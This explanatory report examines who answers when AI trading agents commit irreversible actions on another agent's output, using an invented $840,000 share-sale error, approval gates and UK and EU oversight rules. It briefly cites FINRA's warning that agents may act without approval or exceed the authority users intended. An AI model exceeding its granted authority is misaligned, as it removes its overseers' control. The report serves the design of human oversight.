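# Who answers when an AI agent commits an irreversible action on another agent's output

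## How an AI agent comes to commit an irreversible action

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that uses other software to carry out a task in several steps. It may search files, query a database, fill in a form or send a message. Some agents only produce text for a person to read. Others are authorized to place trades, move money, delete data or renew a prescription, and they often act on another agent's output. In October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK finance, noted that agents can already manage payments and investments and transact with other agents, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

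Some of these actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo them, or can do so only at a loss or with another party's consent. When one goes wrong, several people and companies have usually contributed to it, and it is not obvious which of them should answer. One view is that the person who approved the action should answer. Others hold that it should be a named senior manager, the organisation that put the agent to work, or each party according to what it controlled. Another view is that this question comes too late, and that firms should first limit what an agent can do. All of these views depend on how an agent's suggestion becomes a completed action.

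### What gives an agent its authority

A language model only produces text. Ordinary software around it turns some of that text into requests to other systems, which carry out a request if it arrives with valid credentials, such as a password, a digital key or an access token. Each credential permits certain actions on certain accounts. One key may allow its holder to read an account balance, another to draft an order, and another to send the order to a stock exchange. Together, these permissions make up the agent's authority. An agent with only a read-only key cannot sell any shares, whatever text it produces, but an agent with a trading key can sell millions, and the exchange cannot tell whether anyone intended the sale.

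Someone must first give an agent the authority to act. In an asset management company, the board might give the head of trading authority over the dealing desk. The head of trading lets a portfolio manager deal for a particular fund, and the portfolio manager sets an agent to work on that fund's orders. The agent may then pass part of the job to a second agent. This sequence of people and agents is the delegation chain. The deployer is the company that puts the agent to work and gives it authority. The developer, often a different company, is the organisation that builds the model or the agent software.

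For this question, the most important distinction in an agent's permissions is between proposing an action and committing it. A person can ignore "Sell 40,000 shares" on a screen, but the same words change who owns the shares when they are in a message that an exchange accepts as an order. The FCA's *Mills Review*, published in July 2026, describes a shift from systems that recommend actions to systems that firms empower and train to take them. The executing agent is the one that holds the credentials to carry out the action, and an upstream agent is one whose output the executing agent relies on.

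### The life of an order

Backing out of a share sale costs almost nothing at first, and most of the increase in cost comes at a single step. The sale begins as a proposal, a line in a file that gives the stock, the number of shares and perhaps a minimum price. Nobody outside the firm knows about it, and the portfolio manager, or anyone else who can edit the file, can delete it at no cost.

The approver is the person who must authorise a particular action before the agent carries it out. Once the approver agrees, the proposal becomes a queued order, which waits in the firm's order management system (the software that tracks what the firm means to buy and sell) until the executing agent sends it. Until then, the portfolio manager, a trader or the head of trading can delete it, and so can the executing agent if its instructions allow it. Deletion costs almost nothing because no outsider has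 a claim on the order yet. Pre-trade limits, which are automatic checks on an order's size and price, also apply before the order leaves the firm.

At release, the executing agent uses its credentials to send the order to a broker or an exchange. Execution software usually splits a large order into slices and sends them over minutes or hours, because offering everything at once would push the price down. The firm can cancel whatever it has not yet sold, either directly or through its broker, but the cancellation may arrive too late. A slice priced to sell immediately in a busy stock can sell in a fraction of a second, before a person could read the screen. The commitment point, the last moment at which the firm can stop the action at little cost, therefore comes just before release. Each slice has its own commitment point, so a prompt cancellation can still stop most of a large sale.

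Execution happens when the exchange matches the offer with a buyer. This creates a contract that the seller cannot withdraw from alone. To undo it, the buyer would have to agree, or the exchange would have to annul the trade as an obvious error, which exchanges generally do only when the price is far from the market. A sale 2% below the last price would rarely qualify, however wrong the quantity was. The firm can still restore its holding by buying the same number of shares back at the market price, but it cannot know in advance how much that will cost.

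The trade settles one business day after execution in the United States and two in the United Kingdom, when the shares pass to the buyer and the cash to the seller. The contract binds both sides from execution, so neither can withdraw before settlement. A seller that fails to deliver may face charges and a forced purchase at its own expense.

A transfer on a public blockchain, the kind of shared ledger that records bitcoin payments, has fewer stages. The agent's software signs the transfer with a private key and broadcasts it to the network. The transfer then waits seconds or minutes, depending on the network, to enter the ledger. During that time the sender can sometimes replace it by broadcasting a conflicting transfer with a higher fee. Once the transfer is in the ledger, no broker or exchange can cancel it. Only whoever controls the receiving address can send the money back, and if the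 agent got the address wrong, there may be no such person. A mistaken transfer can therefore lose the whole amount, rather than the difference between two prices, as in a mistaken share sale.

When an agent deletes a database, how much the firm loses depends on the precautions somebody took beforehand. Many databases let a program group its changes and undo them until it issues a "commit" command. But a command that removes an entire database, or the disk it sits on, usually takes effect at once. The firm can't ask a counterparty to return the records or buy them back on a market. It recovers what its last backup holds and loses everything written since. If the agent's credentials also gave it access to the backups, the firm may lose those too.

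### A misread unit and a loss of $840,000

The rest of this discussion uses one invented case. An asset manager runs a fund that holds several million shares in a company trading at $50. The portfolio manager intends to sell 40,000 of them, worth $2 million. Three agents work on the sale. A research agent reads the documents behind the decision and passes on the figures, a sizing agent turns the figures into an order, and an executing agent sends the order to market.

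The document gives the quantity in shares, but the research agent misreads it as a number of 100-share lots and passes it on. The sizing agent correctly multiplies the lots by 100 and drafts a sale of 4,000,000 shares, worth $200 million. The portfolio manager clicks approve. The executing agent queues the order and begins to release it in slices, which pushes the price down. By the time someone cancels the order, 600,000 shares have sold at an average of $49.

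The cancellation saves the 3,400,000 shares that the agent had not yet sold. Of the 600,000 that have gone, the portfolio manager did mean to sell 40,000, so the firm has 560,000 to buy back. By then the price has recovered and the firm pays $50.50. The loss is

560,000 × ($50.50 − $49.00) = $840,000.

The sum leaves out a further $40,000, the difference between $50 and $49 on the shares that the fund did want to sell.

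Six parties could have to answer for some of this:

- The supplier of the research agent, whose product misread the unit.
- The supplier of the sizing agent, whose product did correct arithmetic on a wrong input and did not compare the result with the size of the intended sale.
- The developer of the language model on which the agents run. It has probably never heard of the fund.
- The portfolio manager, who was the approver and clicked.
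- The head of trading, who did not see the order. This is the named accountable person, an identified individual who must explain and answer for the system's conduct whether or not they saw the action.
- The firm, which is the deployer. It chose the agents, connected them to one another and gave the executing agent its credentials.

### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

"Who was responsible for the loss?" can mean at least four things, so people who seem to disagree about the case may just be answering different questions.

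One meaning is causal and concerns whose act or omission made a difference. The usual test is whether the loss would still have happened without the act. There would have been no loss without the misreading, but there would also have been none if the sizing agent had compared its draft with the intended sale, if the portfolio manager had rejected the draft, or if the firm had set a limit that stopped an order of that size. Whoever cancelled the order also affected the size of the loss. If they had cancelled it after 300,000 shares had sold at the same prices, the firm would have had 260,000 to buy back and would have lost $390,000. A cause need not be a person, and the research agent is plainly one of the causes here.

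Blame is a judgement on a person's conduct. It normally requires that the person knew of the danger, or should have known, and could have acted otherwise. Whether the portfolio manager deserves blame depends on facts the story leaves out, such as what the approval screen displayed, how long there was to look at it, and how many similar requests had arrived that morning. There may be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where nobody meets these conditions because no person could have foreseen or controlled what happened.

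Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome to someone who can impose consequences. The head of trading may have to explain to the board or the regulator how the firm tested the agents, who could stop them and why nobody stopped them sooner. That duty exists even if they did everything well. Depending on the explanation, the matter may end there, or they may be fined or lose their job.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for a loss or suffer a penalty. The fund's investors are $840,000 worse off, and somebody has to compensate them or tell them that nobody will. The law can place the duty on a party that is not to blame, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. Contracts can also shift it. For example, a supplier whose software caused an error may owe the firm little if the licence caps its liability.

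The research agent helped cause the loss, but it has no money to pay for it and no job to lose. The firm may owe the full amount even though none of its staff behaved badly.

### What the second agent changes

If a single agent had done the whole job, it would have had both the document and the draft order in its working context and could have compared them, though it might not have. When the firm divides the job, usually only a short message passes from one agent to the next. The executing agent can confirm that the fund owns 4,000,000 shares, that the account is open and that the portfolio manager approved the order. It cannot discover that the figure should have been 40,000, because it has no access to the document. The research agent has the document, but it never receives the order and has no permission to stop it.

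Any doubt in the message can also get lost between agents. Suppose the research agent's output included a remark that the unit was unclear. An order form has a field for the number of shares but probably none for such a remark, so the sizing agent's draft gives the number without it, and the next agent treats the number as settled.

The division also makes the firm's permissions misleading. The research agent has no permission to trade, but its output set the size of a $200 million order. In computer security, a program that misuses its authority on behalf of a party that has none is called a confused deputy. The usual example involves an attacker, but an unintentional mistake upstream can cause the same misuse. A reviewer who checked separately whether each agent's permissions suited its task could approve all three.

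### How far such agents are in use

UK financial firms have widely adopted agents but given them little room to act alone. The figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth joint survey with the FCA, published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within a year. The percentages below are also from DIGIT, and they overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent. The last column applies each kind to the share sale.

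| What the agents do | Share of firms | What it would mean for the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% | Agents draft the order and a person places it |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% | An agent sends any order that meets set conditions, with no click |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% | An agent sends the order, but certain orders need a person's approval |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% | Agents start the sale and carry it out with little human involvement at the time |

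Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. No more than 9% of respondents expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting deployments planned for the coming year. The $840,000 loss therefore illustrates something few of these firms do so far. The deleted database may be closer to what they already do. Coding and office-productivity agents were the most widely deployed types, and an agent that works on software can easily hold credentials that give it access to stored data.

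Surveys elsewhere give different results, seemingly mostly because they ask different questions. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those had given them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. If "autonomy" there includes acting within fixed rules, the gap between these figures and the British ones is much smaller. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 locally licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that 30% of respondents were using agents in their operations, that another 25% were running pilots, and that the uses included some trading-related activity. None of these surveys covers individuals who connect an agent to their own brokerage account.

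The 2024 and 2026 British surveys should be compared with care. The share of respondents using AI of any kind rose from 75% to 86%, but according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), both the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed, and the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covered 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks. It reported that fully autonomous decision-making accounted for 2% of use cases, whereas the 2% reported in 2026 is a share of firms, so the matching figures are not evidence of no change. A firm with one broadly autonomous agent counts the same in the 2026 figure as a firm with a thousand. This matters because the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all the systems that firms reported in 2026 and 62% of those that firms rated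 as highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

The 2024 report gives more detail on who answers for these systems inside a firm. Among firms using AI, 84% had one or more people accountable for their overall AI framework. For particular uses of AI and their outputs, 72% of firms that used AI or planned to said executive leadership was accountable, 64% named developers and data science teams, and 57% named business users. The shares total far more than 100% because most firms named three or more accountable persons or bodies. Such a firm has assigned accountability, but after an $840,000 loss it might still have to work out which of the three should explain what happened.

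Lewis Silkin reports that in 2026 most firms had formal accountability structures, and that business leaders and executive management were typically responsible for AI systems and their outputs. Supervision of systems already in use was weaker. Human approval, review before deployment and supplier checks were common, but DIGIT reports that only around half of firms had ongoing monitoring and around half had periodic system reviews. Firms also knew much less about the systems they bought than the ones they built. For their own systems, 77% relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for third-party systems. In the share sale, the research agent and the sizing agent both came from outside suppliers.

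## The view that the person who approves each action should answer for it

A firm that knows little about how a bought-in agent works can still require a person to approve each order before it goes to the market. It then seems natural that whoever approved a bad order should answer for it. In the share sale, that person is the portfolio manager.

The argument rests mainly on timing. The portfolio manager approves the sale just before the commitment point, when stopping it still costs almost nothing. The research agent's supplier did its work earlier, without knowing that this fund was about to sell these shares, and could not hold the order back. The head of trading could have held it back but did not know it existed. Only the portfolio manager both knew the order was about to go out and could stop it.

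The firm can also identify the approver without an inquiry, because the approval log records a name and a time. Working out why an agent read shares as lots may take weeks, and the supplier may dispute the result. Approvers know they can be identified, so they have a reason to read each request and refuse the ones they don't understand. That incentive may be weaker than it sounds, since people sometimes override warnings without reading them all, as a Citigroup trader apparently did in 2022, but it disappears if nobody has to answer for the approval.

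On this view the portfolio manager is accountable for the click, but not necessarily liable for the loss.

FINRA, the regulator of US brokers, warns in its *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that AI agents may act "without human validation and approval" or exceed the authority their user meant to give them. It suggests that brokers consider where to place human oversight. But the report creates no new requirements, and it does not address who should answer when the overseer approves a mistake.

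### How an approval gate works

The approver can only answer for what they actually agreed to, so the firm has to make sure that the order it sends is the one they saw. A gate for the share sale could work like this:

1. The executing agent prepares the exact order, with the company, the number of shares, the minimum price, the account and the time by which it will finish selling. A request to "proceed with the sale" is too vague, because the agent would fill in the details after the click.
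2. The system fixes the content. It computes a fingerprint of the order, a short string of characters that comes out differently if anyone alters a single digit.
3. A person with authority over the fund sees the request. The screen gives the amount in shares and in dollars, the agent and document that the recommendation came from, the checks that the order has passed, and the likely cost of reversing it.
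4. The person approves or refuses, or the request expires. The system records the outcome against their name, with the time and the fingerprint. If they don't reply, nothing happens.
5. Just before release, ordinary software outside the agents' control computes the fingerprint again. It lets the order go only if the result matches an approval that is still valid.

The executing agent's trading key should work only with a valid approval. If the key were unrestricted, the agent could send an order that nobody had approved, and the approval gate would depend on the agent's good behaviour.

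*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, reproduces a log in which an agent drafts a group email and waits for a person to approve it. The log records who had to approve, through which channel and after which event. The approver asked for a different event date, and the agent began a new draft. A language model decided when to ask for approval, so a misjudgement could let an action go ahead without it. That may be good enough for an email, but a fixed rule should decide when a $200 million order needs approval.

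### When an upstream agent revises its output after approval

Suppose the research agent rereads the document an hour after the portfolio manager approves the order and corrects the quantity to 40,000 shares. If the order is still in the queue, the system should cancel the approval, hold the order and send the manager a new request with the old and new quantities side by side. The executing agent should not substitute the new quantity itself, even though it is right in this case, because another revision may be wrong.

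If the correction arrives after the executing agent has sold 200,000 shares, the agent should stop releasing slices and cancel any waiting at the exchange. The fund will have sold 160,000 shares too many, and buying them back is another irreversible action that needs its own approval at the current price. The record should keep both approvals, since the portfolio manager did agree to sell the first 200,000.

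A revision can also remove the reason for the order without changing the order itself. If the research agent withdrew the profit forecast that justified the sale, the order's fingerprint would still match. To catch this, the system has to record which version of each upstream output the order relied on and reopen the request when one of them changes. Agents may revise their outputs constantly, so the firm will probably want to ignore changes of wording. It should set that rule in advance, and the agent making the revision should have no say in whether its change matters.

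### Why the proposer may not approve

Banks and companies have long required one person to propose a payment and another to approve it, a practice called separation of duties. A clerk who invents a supplier then needs an accomplice to pay it, and a colleague may notice if a clerk types an extra zero. In the email log that Cheng and colleagues reproduce, the approver was the person who had started the task, so approval was a check on the agent's work but not on that person's request.

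The share sale has the same weakness, because the portfolio manager both decided to sell and approved the order. A trader on the dealing desk would be more independent, but would not know that the fund meant to sell 40,000 shares. The firm can avoid this problem by having the portfolio manager enter the intended quantity before the agents start work. The trader can then compare it with the quantity in the order.

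Giving the second check to another agent would be faster and cheaper, but how much it adds depends on whether the two agents fail on the same cases. Suppose each misses 10% of misread units. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. But if the second agent misses 80% of the errors that got past the first, both miss 8%, and the second check catches only a fifth of the errors the first one missed.

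Two agents running on the same model are likely to be nearer the second case, because they were trained on the same data and may misread the same ambiguous phrase. Using a different model helps, but not if it receives only the first agent's message. A checking agent that received "40,000 lots" would confirm that this makes 4,000,000 shares. To find the mistake, it would have to read the document itself, preferably without seeing the first agent's answer.

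### The captain and the dispatcher

At US airlines, two people with different knowledge share the decision to release a flight. Section 121.533 of the federal aviation rules, in eCFR's *Subpart T*, makes the captain and the aircraft dispatcher jointly responsible for a flight's preflight planning, delay and dispatch release. The dispatcher plans flights and follows their progress from the ground. The two may sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely, according to eCFR's *§ 121.663 Responsibility for dispatch release*.

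Two people must agree to release a flight, and the dispatcher must cancel or replan it if either of them thinks it cannot operate safely. Share sales could follow the same rule, requiring two approvals to send a large order and letting either approver hold it.

The release can also lapse. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart U* (2012), a domestic flight may continue from a planned stop without fresh authorization only if it has been on the ground for an hour or less. The limit is six hours for flag operations, which are mostly international, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 121.595*. Similarly, an approval given in the morning should not release a share sale in the afternoon, because prices change while an order is queued, just as weather changes while an aircraft waits.

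The captain takes command once the aircraft is in the air. A legal interpretation by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2010), bars a dispatcher from declaring an in-flight emergency against the captain's judgement, and lets the dispatcher declare one alone only when unable to reach the captain. A trading firm could likewise name one person to take charge if a sale goes wrong halfway through, when there is no time to collect two signatures.

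Aviation rules support the approver view because they make the people who release a flight responsible for releasing it. The same section also makes the airline responsible for operational control, meaning the authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. The comparison has a practical limit, because a captain and a dispatcher consider one flight at a time, while an executing agent may have hundreds of orders ready in a morning.

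### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does more to equip overseers than to hold them to account. Its oversight duties cover high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* does not list share dealing among the high-risk areas, so the fund's three agents may well fall outside these duties.

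The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to stop the system safely and to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The power to reverse output helps little when the action is irreversible, so nearly all the protection has to come from disregarding the output before release.

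Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, but it does for remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance, for example by matching a face on camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. These people check the upstream output, which is the match. In the share sale, the equivalent would be for two people to check the quantity in the document, where the error began, and not just the finished order.

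The two verifiers may be less independent than the rule suggests. According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they can work for the same organization, and one can be the person operating the system. Police, border and asylum authorities are also exempt where EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate. A mistaken match in those settings could lead to someone being wrongly detained, so the exemption may apply where the check matters most.

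The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior employee who can click approve but would get into trouble for refusing lacks that authority. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious enough risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty through their existing governance rules. Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on the provider and the deployer, so they are better support for building an approval gate than for the claim that the approver should answer for the result.

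Neither article applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, postponed from 2 August 2026, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, postponed from 2 August 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum attributes the postponement partly to delays in the technical standards that firms would need in order to comply. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

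### Which actions need a person

If a person had to approve every action, the firm would lose most of the benefit of using agents. Cheng and colleagues propose that large transactions and clinical recommendations should automatically go to a person, while agents handle frequent, low-risk tasks alone. They would reduce reviews as an agent builds a good record, but keep spot checks.

Size alone is a poor guide, because two actions of the same value can differ greatly in how much the firm could get back. A better measure is the loss that would remain after the firm had done all it could to reverse the action. Reviewing an action is worthwhile when

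loss that would remain > cost of the review ÷ (chance of an error × chance that the approver catches it).

Suppose a review costs $20 of someone's time, one action in 1,000 is wrong, and the approver catches half the errors. The threshold is then $20 ÷ (0.001 × 0.5) = $40,000. A blockchain transfer to a wrong address may lose the whole amount, so a person should review transfers above $40,000. In the share sale, the firm lost $1.50 on each $49 share it had to buy back, or about 3%. At that rate, a share sale reaches the threshold at about $1.3 million. Deleting a database of any size might deserve approval if no recent backup exists.

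These figures are invented, and the chance of an error is the hardest one to know, which is why novelty is treated separately. When an agent pays a new recipient, trades an unfamiliar security or starts running on an updated model, its past record is a poor guide to the risk. An order 100 times larger than intended would probably also be far outside the fund's normal pattern, and the gate could have sent it for a second approval for that reason alone.

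The thresholds also have to apply to running totals. Otherwise an agent could sell $200 million of shares in orders of $1 million each without a person approving any of them.

### What a standing mandate commits a person to

A person can approve a whole class of routine actions in advance. The portfolio manager might let the executing agent sell up to 50,000 of the company's shares a day, for at least $48 each, until Friday. This standing mandate is much like the predefined rules under which many British firms already let agents act.

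Whoever signs a mandate has not seen the individual orders, so they cannot fairly answer for them as if they had. But they have accepted the worst outcome the limits allow. Here, the agent could sell 50,000 shares at $48 on a day when the fund wanted to sell none. If the firm bought them back at $50.50, it would lose $125,000. Someone not prepared to explain a loss of that size should set a lower limit. The signer should also know how to withdraw the mandate and check what the agent does under it.

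Aviation has a similar rule for charter and other unscheduled flights. The airline's director of operations may delegate starting, continuing, diverting and ending a flight, but not the responsibility for doing so. By analogy, the portfolio manager still answers for the mandate when an agent does the selling. But if the agent sells 60,000 shares in a day, it has exceeded what anybody approved. The signer may have to explain why nobody noticed, but whoever was supposed to enforce the limit answers for the excess.

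### What the portfolio manager would have had to see

On the view that the approver should answer for an action, the portfolio manager answers for the $840,000 loss. The case against them is stronger than it would be against a trader or a compliance officer because they knew the intended quantity.

Whether that is fair depends largely on what the screen showed. It should have displayed "4,000,000 shares, about $200 million" next to the 40,000 shares in the document, with a note that an agent had converted the figure from lots. It should also have stated that the firm could not withdraw from completed sales, and that each 1% rise in the price before the firm bought back all the shares would cost it roughly $2 million. The portfolio manager would have needed enough time to read all this and the freedom to refuse without having to justify the delay. If they had all of that and still approved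 the sale, it is hard to see why they should not answer for it.

The screen might instead have shown the company's name and a row of green ticks for the account and the fund's holding. Every tick could have been accurate while the quantity was wrong. The portfolio manager should still explain why they approved a sale without looking for its size, but they would have much less to answer for than the people in the firm who designed the screen and decided it was good enough for a $200 million order.

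## The view that a named senior manager should answer for the whole system

On this view, the head of trading in the share sale should answer for how the whole system behaves, including orders they never saw. Long before the portfolio manager saw the approval screen, the head of trading had decided it was good enough. They, or people working for them, had also chosen the three agents, connected them, and decided how many staff would watch them.

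The case for holding a senior manager responsible starts with the volume of orders. If the executing agent has 400 orders ready over an eight-hour day, a single approver has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. The approver can't hire a colleague, slow the agents down or replace a research agent that misreads units, but the head of trading can. If the firm punishes only the approver, the next one will have the same screen and just as little time for each order.

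If the head of trading does without a second reviewer, their budget saves a salary every year, while the fund's investors bear much of the extra risk. A manager who will personally have to explain a loss has a reason to take that risk seriously. Sheldon Mills, who led the FCA's *Mills Review*, makes the related point that some firms racing to adopt AI may treat fines as a cost of growth, and that a penalty on an individual is harder to budget for.

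Naming one person in advance also prevents an argument over who is responsible after a loss. Most British firms list several people and bodies as accountable for AI, and each could otherwise blame the others.

The weakness of this view is that the named manager may not know enough about a particular order to answer for it. The portfolio manager knew that the fund meant to sell 40,000 shares, but the head of trading probably didn't, so it makes little sense to ask the head of trading why they let this order through. They can fairly be expected to explain why a $200 million order could go out on one click, and British law judges senior managers by a similar standard.

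### How the UK regime names a person

A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped punishment for failures before and after the 2008 crisis by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, created in response, has applied to banks since 2016, to insurers since 2018 and to most other financial firms, including asset managers, since December 2019.

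A regulator must approve each person who takes on a senior management function, such as chief executive, before they start. Firms must certify every year that certain less senior employees are fit for their jobs. These include the people who approve the deployment of trading algorithms. Nearly all staff must follow conduct rules, such as acting with integrity and due care.

Whether a head of trading counts as a senior manager depends on the firm. The FCA puts the largest asset managers in an "enhanced" tier, where an executive with overall responsibility for a business area needs its approval even if they are not on the board. At a smaller firm, the approved roles are mostly the chief executive, the other directors or partners, and the heads of compliance and anti-money-laundering. The head of trading there would probably be a certified employee, and the FCA would expect a director to answer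 for the dealing desk. Suppose the asset manager in the share sale is a British firm in the enhanced tier and its head of trading holds an approval.

The firm must give the FCA a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager, setting out what that person is responsible for managing, and submit a new one when those responsibilities change significantly. If the head of trading's statement covers "the dealing desk" and the desk later starts using agents that send orders themselves, the description is still accurate, but the job has changed. A careful firm would add the agents to the statement.

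Banks, insurers and enhanced firms must also keep a responsibilities map, a single document that shows how the firm divides responsibilities among its senior managers and who reports to whom. The map is meant to expose gaps and overlaps between the managers' individual statements. A gap could easily arise in the share sale, where the chief operating officer might answer for software suppliers, the head of investment for research and the head of trading for execution. The misread figure passed from one area to the next, and unless the map includes the links between agents, each manager can say that the error arose in someone else's area. There is no separate senior management function for AI that would combine these responsibilities.

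### What the FCA would have to prove

A senior manager is not automatically at fault when something goes wrong in their area. Section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 contains what the FCA calls the duty of responsibility. To act against the head of trading under it, the FCA must show that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the head of trading was, at that time, the senior manager responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred; and
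- they did not take the steps that a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach or stop it continuing.

The FCA has to prove all of these points. Parliament originally passed a provision requiring senior bankers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but replaced it in 2016 before anyone had to meet it.

The FCA would first need to show that the firm broke a rule, such as those on adequate systems and controls or the more specific ones on testing and limiting trading algorithms. Losing $840,000 is not in itself a breach, since a well-run firm can lose money through a mistake. But a firm whose software would send an order 100 times the intended size on a single approval might well have broken these rules.

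Most of the argument would then be about reasonable steps. Under its guidance, the FCA compares what the manager did with what it could reasonably have expected of someone in that job at that time. It considers what the manager knew or should have known, how large and complex the business was, and whether the manager acted on warnings. It also says it will not judge with hindsight. The FCA would have to show that, before the loss, a competent head of trading would have thought of a check for misread units or another control that would have worked as well.

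Another conduct rule requires senior managers who delegate a responsibility to take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and oversee that person effectively. This rule is hard to apply to agents. Mills notes the Law Commission's position that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. Giving work to an agent probably transfers no responsibility. The head of trading can instead make a deputy responsible for the agents, but would then have to show that the deputy was competent and properly supervised.

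If the FCA succeeds, it can fine the head of trading, censure them publicly or ban them from similar work. The fund's investors receive none of the fine. If the head of trading did take reasonable steps, the FCA has no case against them under this duty, however large the loss. That may leave no individual punished for the loss. This outcome is consistent with the view, as long as "answering for the system" means that the manager explains how they ran it and accepts the consequences if they ran it badly.

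In July 2025 the Treasury proposed reducing the number of roles that need prior approval and taking the certification rules out of statute. The proposals were meant to make the regime cheaper, and they kept senior managers personally accountable.

### Where the Mills Review expects strain

Nearly all of this law predates AI agents that act. Mills sorted the uses of AI by what they leave the person to do and asked how well existing rules would work at each level. The table gives his findings on senior managers, with an example of each role from the share sale.

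| The person's role | What the AI does | In the share sale | How the regime holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps with a defined task on request | An agent summarises the document | Works |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | An agent and the portfolio manager work out the order between them | Works |
| Consultant | Compares options and recommends | An agent recommends a quantity and the portfolio manager decides | Works, though people may need to challenge the output effectively |
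| Approver | Prepares or initiates actions for a person to authorise | The sale as it happened | Becomes more complex |
| Observer | Acts continuously within limits set in advance | The executing agent sells under a standing mandate | Comes under pressure |

The FCA's table labels only the observer a "pressure point", but in the accompanying text Mills warns that, without guidance, the last two roles could each create one. He expects firms to still know whose name is on the statement of responsibilities. He thinks accountability remains clear even for the observer but becomes harder to exercise, because the manager may struggle to show that they had any meaningful control.

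It can be hard to judge whether a senior manager took reasonable steps to oversee an AI system, partly because these systems can be hard to interpret and partly because of model drift, in which a system that performed well in testing gets worse as conditions change. Suppose the head of trading tests the research agent in January, companies change the layout of their documents in March, and the agent misreads a unit in April. The January test was a reasonable step at the time. Whether it was still enough in April depends on how often a careful manager would repeat it, and there is little established practice to settle that.

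Mills describes the resulting danger as a gap between the outcome of an AI decision and the regulator's ability to identify who was responsible in practice. This is a version of the responsibility gap, and naming a manager only partly closes it. The manager can always be called on to explain what happened, but it may be impossible to show that they could have prevented it. Mills thinks future technology might help, through models that are easier to interpret and better tools for checking models before and after deployment, including models supplied by third parties.

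No firm that responded to the review argued for changing the accountability model. This is weaker support than it seems, because senior managers know the present regime, it protects those who can show that they took reasonable steps, and a new one might be stricter. Firms did ask for clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps when AI makes more of the decisions. Ashley Alder, who chairs the FCA, responded that relying on the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, had been critical to keeping pace with AI.

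Mills recommended keeping the regime and explaining it better. He wants the FCA to track how quickly firms are moving towards the approver and observer roles, and to clarify how a senior manager can demonstrate reasonable steps when a decision is spread across connected systems. Firms should be able to show how they monitor agents in operation and detect behaviour outside set bounds. If supervisors find that the current rules don't work, the FCA could adapt them. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) emphasises that Mills did not propose AI-specific regulation.

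Mills also recommends minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers. The UK has no registry of the organisations that operate these agents, and a bank that receives a payment request from one has no standard way to tell whether the agent is genuine or whom it represents. The conditions would include a verifiable mandate that states what the agent may do, within what limits and how the customer can revoke it. Mills would build the standards into the FCA's existing work on open finance (the sharing of customers' financial data with their consent), but he admits that firms may adopt agents faster than that work matures.

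A $200 million share sale falls outside the Mills review. The review covered retail finance and included wholesale markets only where they might affect retail, according to JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services*. The duty of responsibility is the same in both, so the analysis of reasonable steps should also apply to a dealing desk. But Mills did not examine how quickly trading agents act, or how much harder their speed makes them for a manager to control.

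### What the FCA published in October 2026

On 19 October 2026, the FCA followed the review with examples of good and poor practice, including 20 short case studies. The examples apply to tools that a firm builds, buys or receives inside another product, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The asset manager could not treat its research agent as the supplier's responsibility. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA's message has consistently been that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms or vendors.

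The cases on governance are mostly about timing. The Paypers reports that one firm set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses of AI before deployment, while others added governance only after deployment or did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that where firms started late, staff had no clear way to escalate risks or challenge decisions when risks emerged, and that adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Some firms also had no formal process to test, challenge and approve a use of AI, so their records were incomplete.

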